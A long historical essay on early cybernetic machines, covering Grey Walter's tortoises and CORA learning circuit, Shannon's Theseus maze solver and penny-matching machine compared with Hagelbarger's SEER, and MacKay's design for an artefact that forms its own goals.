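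In the dark, the tortoise creeps forward in loops as its steering keeps rotating the wheel. When the eye meets a moderate light, the steering stops and the tortoise runs at full speed in the direction the wheel is pointing. It soon goes off course because the body swings round behind the angled wheel, carrying the eye past the light. The eye then has to make most of a turn to find the light again. By that time the body is pointing more nearly at the lamp, so the wheel stops at a smaller angle. Suppose, using invented figures, that the light is 40 degrees to one side of the body and that the eye loses it once the body has swung 15 degrees. The next run starts with the wheel at 25 degrees and the one after that at 10, so each run is straighter than the last.

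This is crude negative feedback. The photocell detects only whether there is light in front of it, so unlike a torpedo with a microphone on each side, the tortoise has no signal indicating whether to turn left or right. It always turns the same way and stops turning when the light comes into view.

A lamp just bright enough to turn on relay 2 from four feet away is four times as bright from two feet. When the tortoise gets closer still, relay 1 releases, the steering motor starts at half speed, and the tortoise veers away. Its goal is a moderate light, in the range between the strengths of light that work the two relays. Walter fixed that range when he chose the parts, not by setting a dial, but he didn't choose everything that would fall within it. At a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, a tortoise kept approaching women's legs, presumably, Boden says, because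 their nylon stockings reflected the light.

Light-following machines were already familiar as novelties. At a Paris radio exhibition in 1929, visitors could lead a robot dog about with a torch, and it barked when the torch came too close to its nose. The tortoise had a wider range of behaviour, and its two valves produced most of it.

### Why touch overrides light

When something pushes the shell aside, the switch connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first through a capacitor, so that each valve drives the other. A small change at the first valve comes out of the second much larger and keeps growing as it goes round, until the circuit flips from one state to the other. This happens about once a second. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) explains that the relays then alternate between their positions for darkness and for bright light. For about a third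 of the time the tortoise steers hard and pushes gently, and for the rest it does the reverse. It butts the obstacle, turns, and butts again from a new angle until the shell swings free. A steep slope also triggers this behaviour, by tipping the shell.

Walter did not need a separate rule to give touch priority over light, because the same valves amplify the light signal and produce the oscillation, and they cannot do both at once. He mentioned in passing that light still has the small effect of speeding up the oscillation, so the tortoise struggles faster near a lamp. But the light does not attract the machine until its shell is free.

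Suppose a heavy box stands between the tortoise and a lamp and is low enough for the eye to see over. Touching the box cancels the attraction to the light, so the tortoise turns, works its way along the box and gets round the corner. Otherwise the steering would stay locked and the tortoise would push at the box until its battery ran down. The valves oscillate once more after the shell swings free, which helps carry the machine clear before the light controls the steering again. In notes written around 1960 for people setting up a tortoise, Walter remarked that the obstacle seems to put the goal-seeking parts out of action, yet makes the machine more likely to reach its goal. The tortoise shoves lightweight obstacles aside and sometimes leaves them neatly against the wall, which looks like tidying up.

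The loop between the two valves is positive feedback, so it doesn't correct errors itself. It helps because it runs only while the shell is displaced and stops soon afterwards.

This pattern is also the best evidence for Walter's hypothesis. It is his seventh mode, in which A and B drive each other, and it needs one extra connection but no extra valve. But the tortoise gets round a box partly because of how its wheel turns and its shell hangs, which a hypothesis about connections between brain cells does not cover.

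### Two equal lights

In a puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass standing midway between two equal bundles of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A machine that steered by balancing the light on two fixed photocells could similarly head for the empty space between two equal lamps. Walter thought two photocells would make the tortoise a better missile but a worse animal, because it would explore less and would not solve Buridan's problem.

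The tortoise has a single rotating eye, so it detects one lamp before the other. Suppose the lamps stand 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, the eye turns clockwise, and the tortoise's own movement during the scan is ignored. The eye meets the right-hand lamp first if it starts in the 60 degrees between the lamps, and the left-hand lamp first if it starts anywhere in the other 300. Although the lamps are placed symmetrically, the machine is not symmetrical, because its eye turns only one way. An onlooker who knows the starting angle can predict which lamp comes first, while one who does not can say only that the odds are five to one on the left.

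When there are two lamps, the tortoise may not go to the one it sights first, because its path also depends on the exact angle between wheel and body. It will approach one lamp, veer off when the light becomes too bright, and then usually find the other. Walter concluded that this kind of choice requires no mysterious power, "only an ability to change a point of view".

The tortoise is a determinate machine. Its position, the angle of its wheel, the charge in its capacitors and battery, and the light and obstacles around it determine what it does next. Although Walter calls its struggle with obstacles "random" in his notes, the valves oscillate fairly regularly, and the variety comes from the angle at which the shell meets the furniture. A difference of a degree or two at the corner of a box can decide whether the tortoise goes left or right. After that it meets different obstacles and detects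 different lights, so the errors in a forecast grow with every encounter.

Examining the circuit under a tortoise's shell would help a forecaster much less than seeing the homeostat's switches, because the tortoise is unpredictable in the way that Wiener found the weather to be. Walter could fairly claim "free-will in the sense of unpredictability" if he meant only this, but a falling leaf also has free will in that sense. The tortoise, like the torpedo, can take an unpredictable path even when its destination is predictable.

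### The dance in front of the mirror

Walter had fitted the headlamp only to show when the steering motor was running. Because the lamp went out whenever relay 2 came on, it also produced behaviour he had not planned. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, which switched relay 2 on and the lamp off. Once the reflection disappeared, relay 2 went off and the lamp lit again. Walter reported that the machine flickered and jigged in front of its reflection in a way quite specific to that situation. If an animal behaved like this, he wrote in 1950, a biologist would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. In another passage, quoted in Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*, he said that observers might accept this behaviour as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness".

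The dance meets his third condition for a good model, since nobody had built it in on purpose. It also involves minimal self-monitoring, because the machine's own light returns and changes what its motors do. But nothing in the circuit distinguishes the tortoise's lamp from any other light, so the idea of a self comes from the observer, who can see the mirror. If an experimenter put a separate lamp in front of the tortoise and wired that lamp to go out whenever the headlamp did, the tortoise would flicker in the same way, and no one would say that it had recognised itself.

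*Accomplishments of an Artefact*, a typescript from the Institute, concluded more carefully that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the surroundings. This is a reasonable hypothesis about animals. To test it in a machine, Walter would have needed a circuit that compared what the eye received with what the lamp was doing, and the tortoise had no such circuit.

Two tortoises that met face to face also affected each other through their lamps. Each was attracted by the other's light but switched off its own lamp as soon as it detected that light, so the two oscillated together until, in Walter's account, both retreated.

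### What the photographs and film show

The main evidence of what the tortoises did is a set of long-exposure photographs taken at Walter's house, probably in late 1949 or early 1950. Each tortoise carried a lit candle, and the flame traced its path in the photograph. The captions in *Accomplishments of an Artefact* date from 1953 or later. Holland is not sure that Walter wrote them, but he is confident that Walter at least approved them. Holland compared them with the photographs and found several of them exaggerated.

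Holland found the mirror photograph the least convincing. It shows a regular alternation of approach and retreat, unlike the irregular path Walter drew in his 1950 article. The brightest light in the mirror was the tortoise's candle, which did not go out when the tortoise saw it. Holland thinks the tortoise was probably heading for the reflected candle, bumping into the glass and backing off. He does not rule out a real mirror dance, but this photograph does not record one. The candles also cast doubt on a picture that supposedly shows Elmer and Elsie responding to each other's headlamps, because they were bright enough to attract a tortoise. The caption to another photograph mentions that Elsie chased the reflection of her own candle in a polished fire-screen.

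According to another caption, a bright lamp attracts the tortoise and then repels it, so that it circles at a distance in "a search for optima rather than maxima". This may be why it circles, but it would also circle if its eye kept losing the lamp and finding it again, and the track does not show which happened. In the picture of the two equal lights, Elsie goes to the left-hand candle and then makes a long run across to the other. Holland cannot explain the second half of that run, because there seems to be no light in the right place to draw her along it.

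The BBC filmed both tortoises for a newsreel at about the same time. Holland noticed that one of them did not respond to obstacles and that part of the film runs at double speed. Someone had almost certainly disconnected Elsie's steering for the final scene, in which she heads straight for her hutch.

That scene was meant to show one of Walter's boldest claims. As a tortoise's battery runs down, its valves amplify less, so a bright lamp should stop repelling it. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside the hutch. In theory, a fully charged tortoise would avoid the hutch, one with a low battery would go in to recharge, and the lamp would drive it out again once it had charged. The machine's condition would thus change its goal without anyone touching a control. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, but Holland found no record of the full cycle ever working. Walter admitted that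 most of the creatures, left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement had no charger.

Despite these doubts, Holland concludes that much of the surviving evidence supports Walter's descriptions. The photographs show the tortoises exploring in loops, approaching light and escaping from obstacles, and the circuit accounts for all of this behaviour. The photographs are much weaker evidence for the captions' claims about memory, moderation and recognition.

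More evidence came in the 1990s. Elmer and Elsie had disappeared after 1951. That year W. J. "Bunny" Warren, an engineer at the Institute, built six sturdier tortoises, three of which were shown at the Festival of Britain. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* recounts that in 1995, after months of searching, Holland found a surviving tortoise in the Islington basement of Walter's son Nicolas. It still worked but was too fragile for long experiments, so he and his colleagues built two replicas of it, Amy and Ninja, with Warren's help. According to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, the replicas accurately reproduce the original behaviour.

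The replicas are good evidence that the circuit produces the four patterns in a working machine. They are less useful for judging Elmer and Elsie, because they copy the 1951 design and use modern motors instead of the unreliable originals. They have also not managed to recharge themselves. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* suggests that this may only need finer adjustment of the relays and the right level of light in the room, but nobody has yet shown that the change of goal, though plausible as a design, works.

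### CORA and the police whistle

Elmer and Elsie could not learn. After a hundred collisions with the same stool, a tortoise would respond to the next one exactly as it had before. Walter's *A Machine that Learns* (Scientific American, 1951) presented a circuit that could learn. He called the circuit CORA, for Conditioned Reflex Analogue, and called a tortoise equipped with it *Machina docilis*, the teachable machine. CORA imitated the conditioned reflexes of Ivan Pavlov's dogs. Walter had worked on conditioning with a visiting team of Pavlov's students while he was a student at Cambridge.

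The CORA circuit has two inputs. One, such as a light, already produces a response, and the other, such as a whistle, does not. The circuit detects when the two occur close together and stores a trace of each coincidence. After enough repetitions, often between 10 and 20 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet the Roomba’s Ancestor*, the whistle alone produces the response. If the trainer keeps blowing the whistle without showing the light, the link fades.

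Accounts conflict on whether CORA ever travelled inside a moving tortoise. Boden says that Walter connected it to a tortoise's circuitry but never built it into a mobile one. She must be right about the surviving device, which Warren built in about 1953. The Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953* gives its size as 330 by 230 by 310 millimetres, while Walter recommended a wheelbase of only about 150 millimetres for a tortoise. But there was probably an earlier version. In January 1951 the journalist Chapman Pincher reported from a conference in Paris on a red-and-black tortoise called Cora, which moved towards a torch and, after twenty pairings, responded to a whistle alone. Walter also published a separate circuit for a tortoise and spoke of experiments with a moving model. Most likely, he briefly fitted a learning circuit into a tortoise in about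 1951 but never mounted the later box in one.

Walter described these experiments to a discussion group on child development. The tortoise had to get round a stool to reach its hutch. He blew a police whistle and kicked the machine, and after about a dozen repetitions it responded to the whistle as it would to a collision. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the tortoise detoured around the empty space.

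The detour shows that CORA's learning did not depend on whether its behaviour succeeded. CORA formed a link, and so changed its responses lastingly, because two signals had arrived together. The homeostat, by contrast, kept a setting because that setting had ended the trouble. Ashby had drawn the same distinction between his own training experiment and Pavlov's.

Walter then tried to teach two associations at once. An English police whistle sounds two notes together, and each can be blown separately. He trained one learning circuit to treat one note as a sign of an obstacle and a second circuit to treat the other note as a sign of food. When he blew both notes, the tortoise went into a dark part of the room, circled there for about five minutes and did not respond to stimulation. It recovered after he left it alone. He said he could also have switched the circuits off and started again, or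 cut the learning circuit out. He compared the three remedies with rest, shock and surgery for human patients.

Walter told the story differently in 1972. In this version he had blown only the note for food, and the machine had dodged and wavered because its filter was too poor to separate the notes reliably. In the first version, the trouble came from a conflict between two learned responses. Walter's 1972 account called the result neurotic, but either version needs only two circuits sending incompatible commands to the same pair of motors.

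At the end of his 1951 article, Walter accepted that he could add more circuits and inputs, but only with some loss of stability. This is awkward for his hypothesis that a brain's abilities come from the richness of its connections, because each new circuit can also interfere with all the others. The number of pairs that might conflict rises from one with two circuits to 45 with ten.

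## Shannon's maze solver and penny-matching machine

In March 1951, at the eighth Macy conference, Claude Shannon showed a machine that found its way through a maze by trial and error. On its second run it went to the goal without a mistake. Walter's first tortoises could not learn, and his CORA circuit linked two signals whether or not the link helped the tortoise. Shannon's machine recorded where it had gone, and the record became a usable route as soon as the machine reached the goal.

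Shannon built two maze solvers, and accounts often confuse them. The first, which he showed at a conference in 1951, had a metal finger that moved about the maze. The web page *Maze-Solving Mouse* dates it to 1950. The second, more famous machine had a wooden mouse that ran through the maze. Sugimoto (2010), in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, distinguishes the two using a typescript among Shannon's papers. The typescript describes the finger machine but already has the name Theseus in its title and mentions the idea of a magnetic mouse, which helps explain the confusion. For example, *The Man-Machines*, a chapter in Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, puts the mouse at the 1951 conference.

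### The exploring rule

The maze was a five-by-five grid of squares, and Shannon could stretch wire barriers between any of them as long as every square kept one side open. Two motors moved the finger, one east and west and the other north and south. When the finger touched a barrier, it closed an electrical circuit, and the machine drew the finger back to the centre of the square. The goal was a metal disc that the operator could pin into a socket in any square. When the finger touched the disc, a lamp lit, a bell rang and the motors stopped.

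About 75 relays controlled the machine, and 50 of them formed its memory, two for each square. Two relays have four combinations, so each pair could store the direction (north, south, east or west) in which the finger had last left its square. The machine therefore stored neither a map of the barriers nor the location of the goal.

When the finger entered a square while exploring, the machine read the remembered direction, rotated it 90 degrees anticlockwise, and tried to move the finger that way. If a barrier stopped the finger, the machine rotated the direction another 90 degrees and tried again. It skipped the side the finger had just entered by the first time that side came up, and used it only if it came up again. Suppose the finger last left a square to the east and now enters from the south. The machine tries north, then west, skips south, and tries east. If all three are closed, it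 tries north and west again and then goes back out to the south.

Shannon added the skipping during development. Without it, the finger often went straight back the way it had come, and solving a maze took about three times as long. The finished machine usually needed between 100 and 200 moves, and never more than 1,000, even in the hardest maze with the least helpful directions left in memory.

Reaching the goal switched the machine to another rule. From then on, in each square, it simply sent the finger in the remembered direction.

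### How a blind alley drops out

A maze of four squares shows why this works. Square B is north of A, and the goal, D, is north of B. C is a blind alley east of B. All the other sides are closed, and every square's memory happens to be set to south.

| Square | Direction in memory | What the finger does | New direction in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | South | Hits a barrier to the east, leaves to the north | North |
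| B | South | Leaves to the east | East |
| C | South | Hits barriers to the east and north, skips west, hits south, then east and north again, and leaves to the west | West |
| B, again | East | Leaves to the north | North |
| D | South | Touches the goal and stops | South |

The first run takes four moves and six collisions. If someone puts the finger back in A, it goes north to B and north again to D, in two moves with no collisions. It skips the detour because B can store only one direction, and when the finger left B to the north, that direction replaced east, which had led into the alley. C still stores west, so a finger placed there will go to B and then on to the goal.

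The same thing happens in any maze. When the finger leaves a square for the last time, it enters a neighboring square. Unless that square is the goal, the finger must leave it later. Each remembered direction therefore leads either to the goal or to a square that the finger last left more recently. The path cannot return to an earlier square, so it must end at the goal.

Sugimoto's claim that the remembered directions give the shortest route to the goal is guaranteed to hold only when there is just one route. In a ring of four squares, with the goal immediately east of the start and every memory set to east, the machine tries north first, goes round the other three sides and reaches the goal in three moves. It will keep taking three moves when one would be enough, because nothing in its circuits compares routes.

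### The "neurosis" and the counter

The machine could get stuck in a loop if someone changed the maze after it had solved it. Suppose a new barrier in the four-square maze blocks the way from B to D, and a longer way opens from C through a fifth square to D. The finger starts in A and goes north to B, where it hits the new barrier. The machine then tries west, which is also blocked, and south, which is open, so the finger returns to A. The remembered direction is still north for A and is now south for B, so the finger moves back and forth between them indefinitely.

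The conference audience called this a neurosis. It could occur only after the machine had solved a maze, because during exploration the machine rotated the remembered direction each time it returned to a square, and so tended to leave by a different exit.

Shannon had already provided a remedy, a "discouragement circuit" that counted the squares the finger passed through. If the finger had not reached the goal by the 24th move, the circuit returned the machine to exploring. He chose 24 because a route through a maze of 25 squares can have at most 24 moves without repeating a square, so a finger that had not reached the goal by then must have visited some square twice. In the example, the finger would go from A to B and back twelve times, start exploring, and reach D by the new route four moves later.

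This is very crude self-monitoring. The counter shows only that the search has gone on too long. It cannot distinguish a loop from a long way round or show where the loop is, and it takes just as long to end a loop of two squares as a loop of twenty. In Ashby's terms, the number of moves acts as an essential variable, and when it passes its limit, a slower feedback loop changes how the faster one works. At that point the homeostat tried the next setting in a random series, while Shannon's machine always returned to the same exploring rule.

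Shannon described another machine with this problem in his 1953 survey, *Computers and Automata*. McCallum and Smith had built a device for solving logical puzzles with up to seven statements, each true or false. It kept switching the statements in unsatisfied conditions between true and false and left the rest alone. This was usually faster than trying all 128 combinations, but Shannon noted that this kind of feedback can oscillate for ever. McCallum and Smith recommended making the switching as random as possible so that the device would eventually break out of the oscillation.

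The maze solver was a determinate machine because it had no random element. Hendrik Bode, whose simple straight-line method had competed with Wiener's predictor, wrote in an internal Bell Laboratories document of 1951 that a few rules about leaving squares completely determined the machine's behaviour, though this had not been evident beforehand. Someone watching the finger could not see the memory, which could be in any of 2^50 states, more than a quadrillion. Depending on the state of the memory, the finger might take different paths from the same square in the same maze.

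The audience also raised the case of a maze with no goal in it. The machine would just go on searching, and the social scientist Larry Frank remarked, "It is all too human." The discouragement circuit would not have stopped it, because that circuit could only start a search. A few years later, Scheffler's example of a cat waiting at a hole with no mouse behind it posed the same problem for the 1943 definition of purpose. The maze solver's finger received no signal from the goal until it touched it, so nothing measured the distance between them, and the machine moved in the same way whether the goal was there or not. Its movement was a search because a circuit would stop the motors if the finger touched the goal.

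The conference's editors thought the machine was not much like a real rat, but they found its mechanics "strikingly similar to the notions held by certain learning theorists about rats". Soni and Goodman take this as scepticism about the machine, though it reads at least as much like a joke about the theorists.

### Theseus and the telephone company

For the mouse, Shannon kept the main circuits and covered them with a metal floor. An electromagnet moving under the floor pulled the mouse by a two-inch bar magnet in its body. The mouse had three wheels and copper whiskers, which closed a circuit when they touched one of the aluminium fences. The fences fitted into 40 slots, each full or empty, which gave 2 to the power 40 arrangements, or "more than a million million different mazes" in the words of a 1952 article reprinted on the web page *"Theseus" Maze-Solving Mouse*, though some of those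 arrangements shut the mouse in. The first run took a minute or two, and a run over ground the mouse had already explored took 12 to 15 seconds.

According to the article, the machine had 90 relays, 40 to direct the movements and 50 for the memory, though Shannon wrote in 1953 of about 110. None of the relays was in the mouse, and Shannon liked to point out that the maze was solving the mouse rather than the other way around.

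Shannon said that the device showed four abilities "at a very primitive level". It solved a problem by trial and error, repeated the solution without the errors, added new information to a partial solution, and forgot a solution that no longer applied. The last two abilities follow from giving each square its own memory. If the mouse was put in a part of the maze it had never visited, it explored until it reached a familiar square and then ran straight to the goal. The squares it had just crossed now held directions too. If someone moved a fence, the mouse had to explore again near the change but could still use the stored directions beyond it. The homeostat could not keep part of a solution, since any new setting of its switches could upset everything else.

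Bell Laboratories presented all this as telephone research. The 1952 article said that the mouse existed to provide knowledge that would "help improve telephone service", and the in-house magazine of its parent company, AT&T, said much the same under the headline "Mighty (Memory) Mouse". In a short film for the public, Shannon explained the maze and then told viewers that the laboratories were concerned with improving their telephone system. (He ended it by shutting the mouse in a square with no exit and remarking that, like the rest of us, it sometimes found itself in such a situation.)

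The maze solver did have some connection to telephone switching. Telephone exchanges used the same relays, had to find a free path through a network of switches, and needed memory to do it. Shannon had written an unpublished paper in 1949 on how much memory an exchange requires, and his typescript on the finger machine stressed the memory circuit and listed it among the things the company might patent. But the company also had a reason to insist on the connection, because the Justice Department had brought an antitrust suit against AT&T and its manufacturing arm in 1949. The settlement of 1956 kept the group out of any outside business in computers. Soni and Goodman add that the company's managers had to avoid appearing to spend a regulated monopoly's profits on toys.

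By 1975 the official account had changed. *Mission Communications*, a history Bell Laboratories published of itself that year, still mentioned telephone relays but credited the mouse with prompting researchers to use the logical power of computers for work other than calculation. Sugimoto traces this view to the internal discussions of 1951, in which Bode used the maze solver to argue that computing and switching were both matters of logic. She concludes that nobody in the 1950s connected the maze solver directly with computers, and that the link was a later interpretation.

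This is largely right about the company's publicity, but it goes too far about Shannon. In the film, he said that Theseus had a small computing machine for a brain. In *Computers and Automata*, he wrote that its relays formed a memory and a computing circuit, arranged somewhat like those of a digital computer. Shannon had therefore publicly made, at the time, the comparison that the later account emphasized.

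### Two machines that play matching pennies

Only Shannon could change the problem in the maze, but in a game the machine's opponent can change it at every move. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails and then show their choices. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had analysed the game in their theory of games. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin will win half the time in the long run, and no more, whatever his opponent does. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", a schoolboy wins steadily at a similar game by working out how each opponent thinks. In a March 1953 memorandum titled "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine", which LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes, Shannon wrote that his machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's".

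Shannon's design was a simplified version of SEER, a machine by his colleague David Hagelbarger. In the abstract of his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger gave a telephone company's reason for building it: a machine that can adjust itself to a changing environment might be valuable to an industry that serves many people with changing needs.

Both machines played to match the human player's choice, and both sorted the recent past into eight situations. Shannon's list, which Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints, covers the player's last two plays. The situations differ in whether he won or lost the first play, whether he then kept or changed his choice, and whether he won or lost the second, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For each situation, Shannon's machine stored whether the player had next kept or changed his choice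 the last two times it arose. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

Suppose a player loses with heads, switches to tails and loses again. The last two times this happened, he then switched back, so the machine predicts another switch and plays heads. If he plays heads, the machine wins. If he stays with tails, he wins, and the machine will guess at random the next time this situation comes up, because his last two responses to it now differ.

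In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) set out the rules of both designs and ran them in software.

| | Hagelbarger's SEER | Shannon's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Situation defined by | The machine's own last two results, and whether it changed its choice between them | The player's last two results, and whether he changed his choice between them |
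| Memory for each situation | A counter from −3 to +3 showing whether keeping or changing would have won, and the machine's last two results | What the player did the last two times |
| Follows its memory | Always after two wins, three times in four after one | When the player did the same thing both times |
| Guesses at random | After two losses | In all other cases |

The important difference between Shannon's machine and Hagelbarger's SEER is how fast their memories change. Once a SEER counter stands at +3, the player has to go against it four times before it points the other way. Shannon's machine drops a habit after one exception and adopts the opposite habit after two. But SEER monitors its own success as well as the player's behaviour, and relies on its memory less when it is losing. Breazu and colleagues think the main difference is that Shannon's machine models its opponent. However,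 the two machines' sets of eight situations contain the same information, because anyone who knows which plays the machine won, and whether it changed its own choice, can work out whether the player changed his.

Shannon's version used about half as many relays as Hagelbarger's, and people at the laboratories disagreed about which was better, so they built a third machine as umpire, connected the two, and let them play several thousand games. Hagelbarger reported that the smaller machine won through its agility, by about 55 to 45, probably meaning percentages. In 3,000 games between equal players, chance would seldom move either one's share of wins more than two percentage points from 50, so a lead of that size is good evidence that Shannon's machine was stronger.

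The software versions gave a similar result. In ten matches of 200 plays each, Shannon's design won by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. SEER was ahead in three matches after 50 plays, but in none after 100. Both designs need time to collect a record, and until then the results are mostly luck.

The evidence about human players is weaker. Breazu and colleagues write that the machines usually beat people, but they give no scores and warn that results depend heavily on who is playing.

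### Measuring how predictable a player is

If a player chooses at random, as if by tossing a fair coin, no machine can win more than half its games in the long run. If a machine keeps winning more than half, the player's choices must depend on something the machine has recorded. The score therefore measures how predictable the player is, and nobody has to settle whether he chose freely.

Take a player who, in a given situation, repeats his usual response with probability q, independently each time. The best possible predictor always bets on that response and wins a fraction q of the games. Shannon's machine does less well, because two exceptions in a row mislead it and a mixed record makes it guess. Adding up the cases gives it a winning rate of

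q² + (1 − q)²

and Shannon's measure of information gives the uncertainty in the player's next choice.

| How often the player repeats his usual response | Best possible winning rate | Shannon's machine | Uncertainty per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 0.97 bit |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 0.81 bit |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.47 bit |

Weak habits are therefore hard to detect. A player who follows his habit 60 per cent of the time gives Shannon's machine a lead of only 52 to 48, too small to distinguish from luck in a few hundred games. The machine's quickness is also of little use against a steady habit, and Hagelbarger's slower counter should do rather better.

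A machine that always predicted that the player would repeat his last choice in the same situation would have the same winning rate as Shannon's in this table. The random guesses help when the player knows the rule. He could beat the simpler machine every time by doing the opposite of what he did last time in that situation. Against Shannon's machine, he must first make the same choice twice in a situation so that the machine will predict it again, and he wins only half the time while doing so. He can then make the opposite choice and be certain to win. Certain wins and even chances alternate, so he wins three games in four, provided he can keep eight separate records in his head. The randomness serves the machine's goal by making it harder to predict, unlike the randomness of the roulette wheel that Rosenblueth and colleagues had used as their example of purposelessness.

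The score also depends on the machine. A player might follow a pattern that repeats every five plays and look nearly random to a machine that uses only the last two. Breazu and colleagues wrote a program that searches the whole history of a match for the longest stretch resembling the latest plays, and predicts that the opponent will continue as he did after that stretch. It beat Shannon's design by an average of 113.7 to 86.3 over 200 plays, and SEER by nearly as much. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) presents a later algorithm that keeps revising a model of how its human opponent makes decisions. A score of 50 per cent means only that one particular machine could not predict the player better than chance, while a higher score, over enough games, shows that his choices in that match were at least partly predictable.

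### Learning, by Shannon's definition

In *Computers and Automata*, Shannon admitted that learning is hard to define in a way everyone will accept, and offered a rough formulation. A machine or organism is learning to adapt to a class of environments if its success in them, measured over periods short compared with its life, tends to improve with time. This learning is "relative to the measure of success chosen", and it is greater when the class of environments is wider and more complex.

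By this definition Theseus learned a maze, since it cut a run of a minute or two to about 15 seconds, but it did not learn to solve mazes in general. After a hundred mazes it began the next with the same exploring rule and a set of directions left over from the last, so it could not be expected to do better than it had on the first. The penny-matching machine learned players' habits when they had them. Against a player who knew its rule and exploited it perfectly, its winning rate would have fallen from a half to a quarter as its memory filled, so in that environment the same circuit would have done the opposite of learning.

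Shannon did not think the machines of his day were close to brains. The brain had a million times as many elements as the largest computer, worked reliably with unreliable parts, and largely organised itself. He wrote that computers looked like "idiot savants" beside it, and that most of them had no significant sensory contact with the real world. Game-playing machines that learn reminded him of Mark Twain's remark that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does anything about it. He listed several ways such a machine might learn, from keeping whatever succeeded to analysing its own mistakes and drawing general principles from them.

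A machine could surprise its builders without learning. Shannon and his colleague E. F. Moore had made one that played Hex, a game in which each side tries to join two opposite edges of a board with a chain of pieces. It treated the pieces as positive and negative electric charges and chose its move from a particular point in the resulting field. It won about 70 per cent of its games against people when it moved first, and it often made odd-looking moves that its designers recognised as sound only after analysing them. These moves could surprise them because, although they had chosen the rule and the goal and could have calculated any move in advance, they had not done so.

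Shannon thought games suited such work because they give a machine a sharply limited environment and a clearly defined goal, as his maze did. Theseus could replace a route that no longer worked, and a counter in the earlier machine could end a hopeless search, but neither machine could change its own goal.

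## MacKay's design for an artefact that monitors itself and forms its own goals

Donald MacKay, a physicist at King's College London and a member of the Ratio Club, designed a mechanism that would set some of its own goals. He developed the design in a series of papers, from *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, which he read in November 1950 and published in 1951, to "The Epistemological Problem for Automata" of 1956, but these presented an argument and not a finished machine. MacKay knew electronics, and his doctoral thesis, listed on the web page *Donald MacKay*, was on solving the equations of physics with electronic circuits. But he thought that building an artificial man was "doubtless impracticable", and he asked only whether known kinds of parts could in principle make up such a mechanism.

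MacKay explained the design most simply in November 1952 to the Victoria Institute, a society for discussing philosophy and science in relation to Christianity. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) used "artefact", meaning any constructed mechanism, instead of "machine", because people had come to use "machine" for a servile thing "without any power of forming or adopting purposes of its own". By that definition, no machine could have its own purposes.

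### A goal, a code and two copies

The design starts from a thermostat's feedback loop, in which the goal is the level someone has preset. But the loop doesn't require a person to change that level, and the rest of the design depends on this.

To deal with more than a temperature, the artefact has to represent its surroundings. MacKay suggested a code based on the game of twenty questions. Each fact gets a number whose digits record the answers to a standard list of questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so twenty digits can distinguish 1,048,576 facts. The calculator can then reason by arithmetic. If one digit stands for "Is it a dog?" and another for "Is it an animal?", it can apply the rule that dogs are animals by setting the second digit to 1 whenever the first is 1. Such an artefact could discuss a suitably limited subject with a person, and MacKay gave chess as an example.

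Such an artefact is still determinate, however flexible its replies. MacKay's test for this is whether two identical copies that receive identical information always act in exactly the same way. The test works better as a definition than as an experiment. A difference of one degree at the corner of a box would soon send two of Walter's tortoises in different directions, although both are determinate, and no one can supply an exact copy of a person. MacKay left his readers to decide how far the test would show people to be determinate, and remarked only that people commonly suppose it would not.

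An engineer could make the artefact less predictable by adding some randomness, as Turing had also suggested. MacKay was more interested in the opposite approach of starting with a mechanism that acts at random and then organising it.

### The word-printing machine

MacKay's example was a large typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word. Left to itself, it punches keys at random and prints a jumble. He then supposed that one could weight the odds according to the words just printed. After "eaten my", a word for food is much more likely to make sense than a word for something inedible, so the machine should favour food words in proportion to that likelihood.

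MacKay called the labour of supplying all these odds by hand "prodigious". Even if the machine uses only the last two words, there are 25 million possible pairs, and each pair needs a weight for each of 5,000 next words. That makes 125 billion weights, or more than twelve for every nerve cell in the brain by MacKay's count of ten billion. He therefore proposed that the machine acquire the weights itself, by a kind of natural selection. It would receive signals showing whether its latest sequence meant anything, and these would make successful sequences more probable and unsuccessful ones less so.

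MacKay's talk gave no formula for this, so the rule here is invented for illustration. Suppose that after "eaten my" the machine chooses among "supper", "lunch", "apple", "umbrella" and "Tuesday", each with a probability of 0.2. It picks "supper", and a trainer signals success. The machine multiplies the probability of "supper" by 1.5, giving 0.3. The five values now add up to 1.1, so it divides each by 1.1 to bring the total back to 1. "Supper" then has a probability of about 0.27, and each of the other words about 0.18.

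| Successes of "supper" so far | Chance of "supper" | Chance of each other word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The invented rule is badly flawed because it can leave the machine printing almost nothing but "supper", even though "lunch" and "apple" also make sense. If "supper" happens to get ahead, the machine strikes it more often and so rewards it more often. A better rule would move each weight towards the frequency with which that word follows "eaten my" in English, which is closer to what MacKay asked for. Selection by success can therefore lead to varied output or to the repetition of one word, depending on how the engineer writes the rule.

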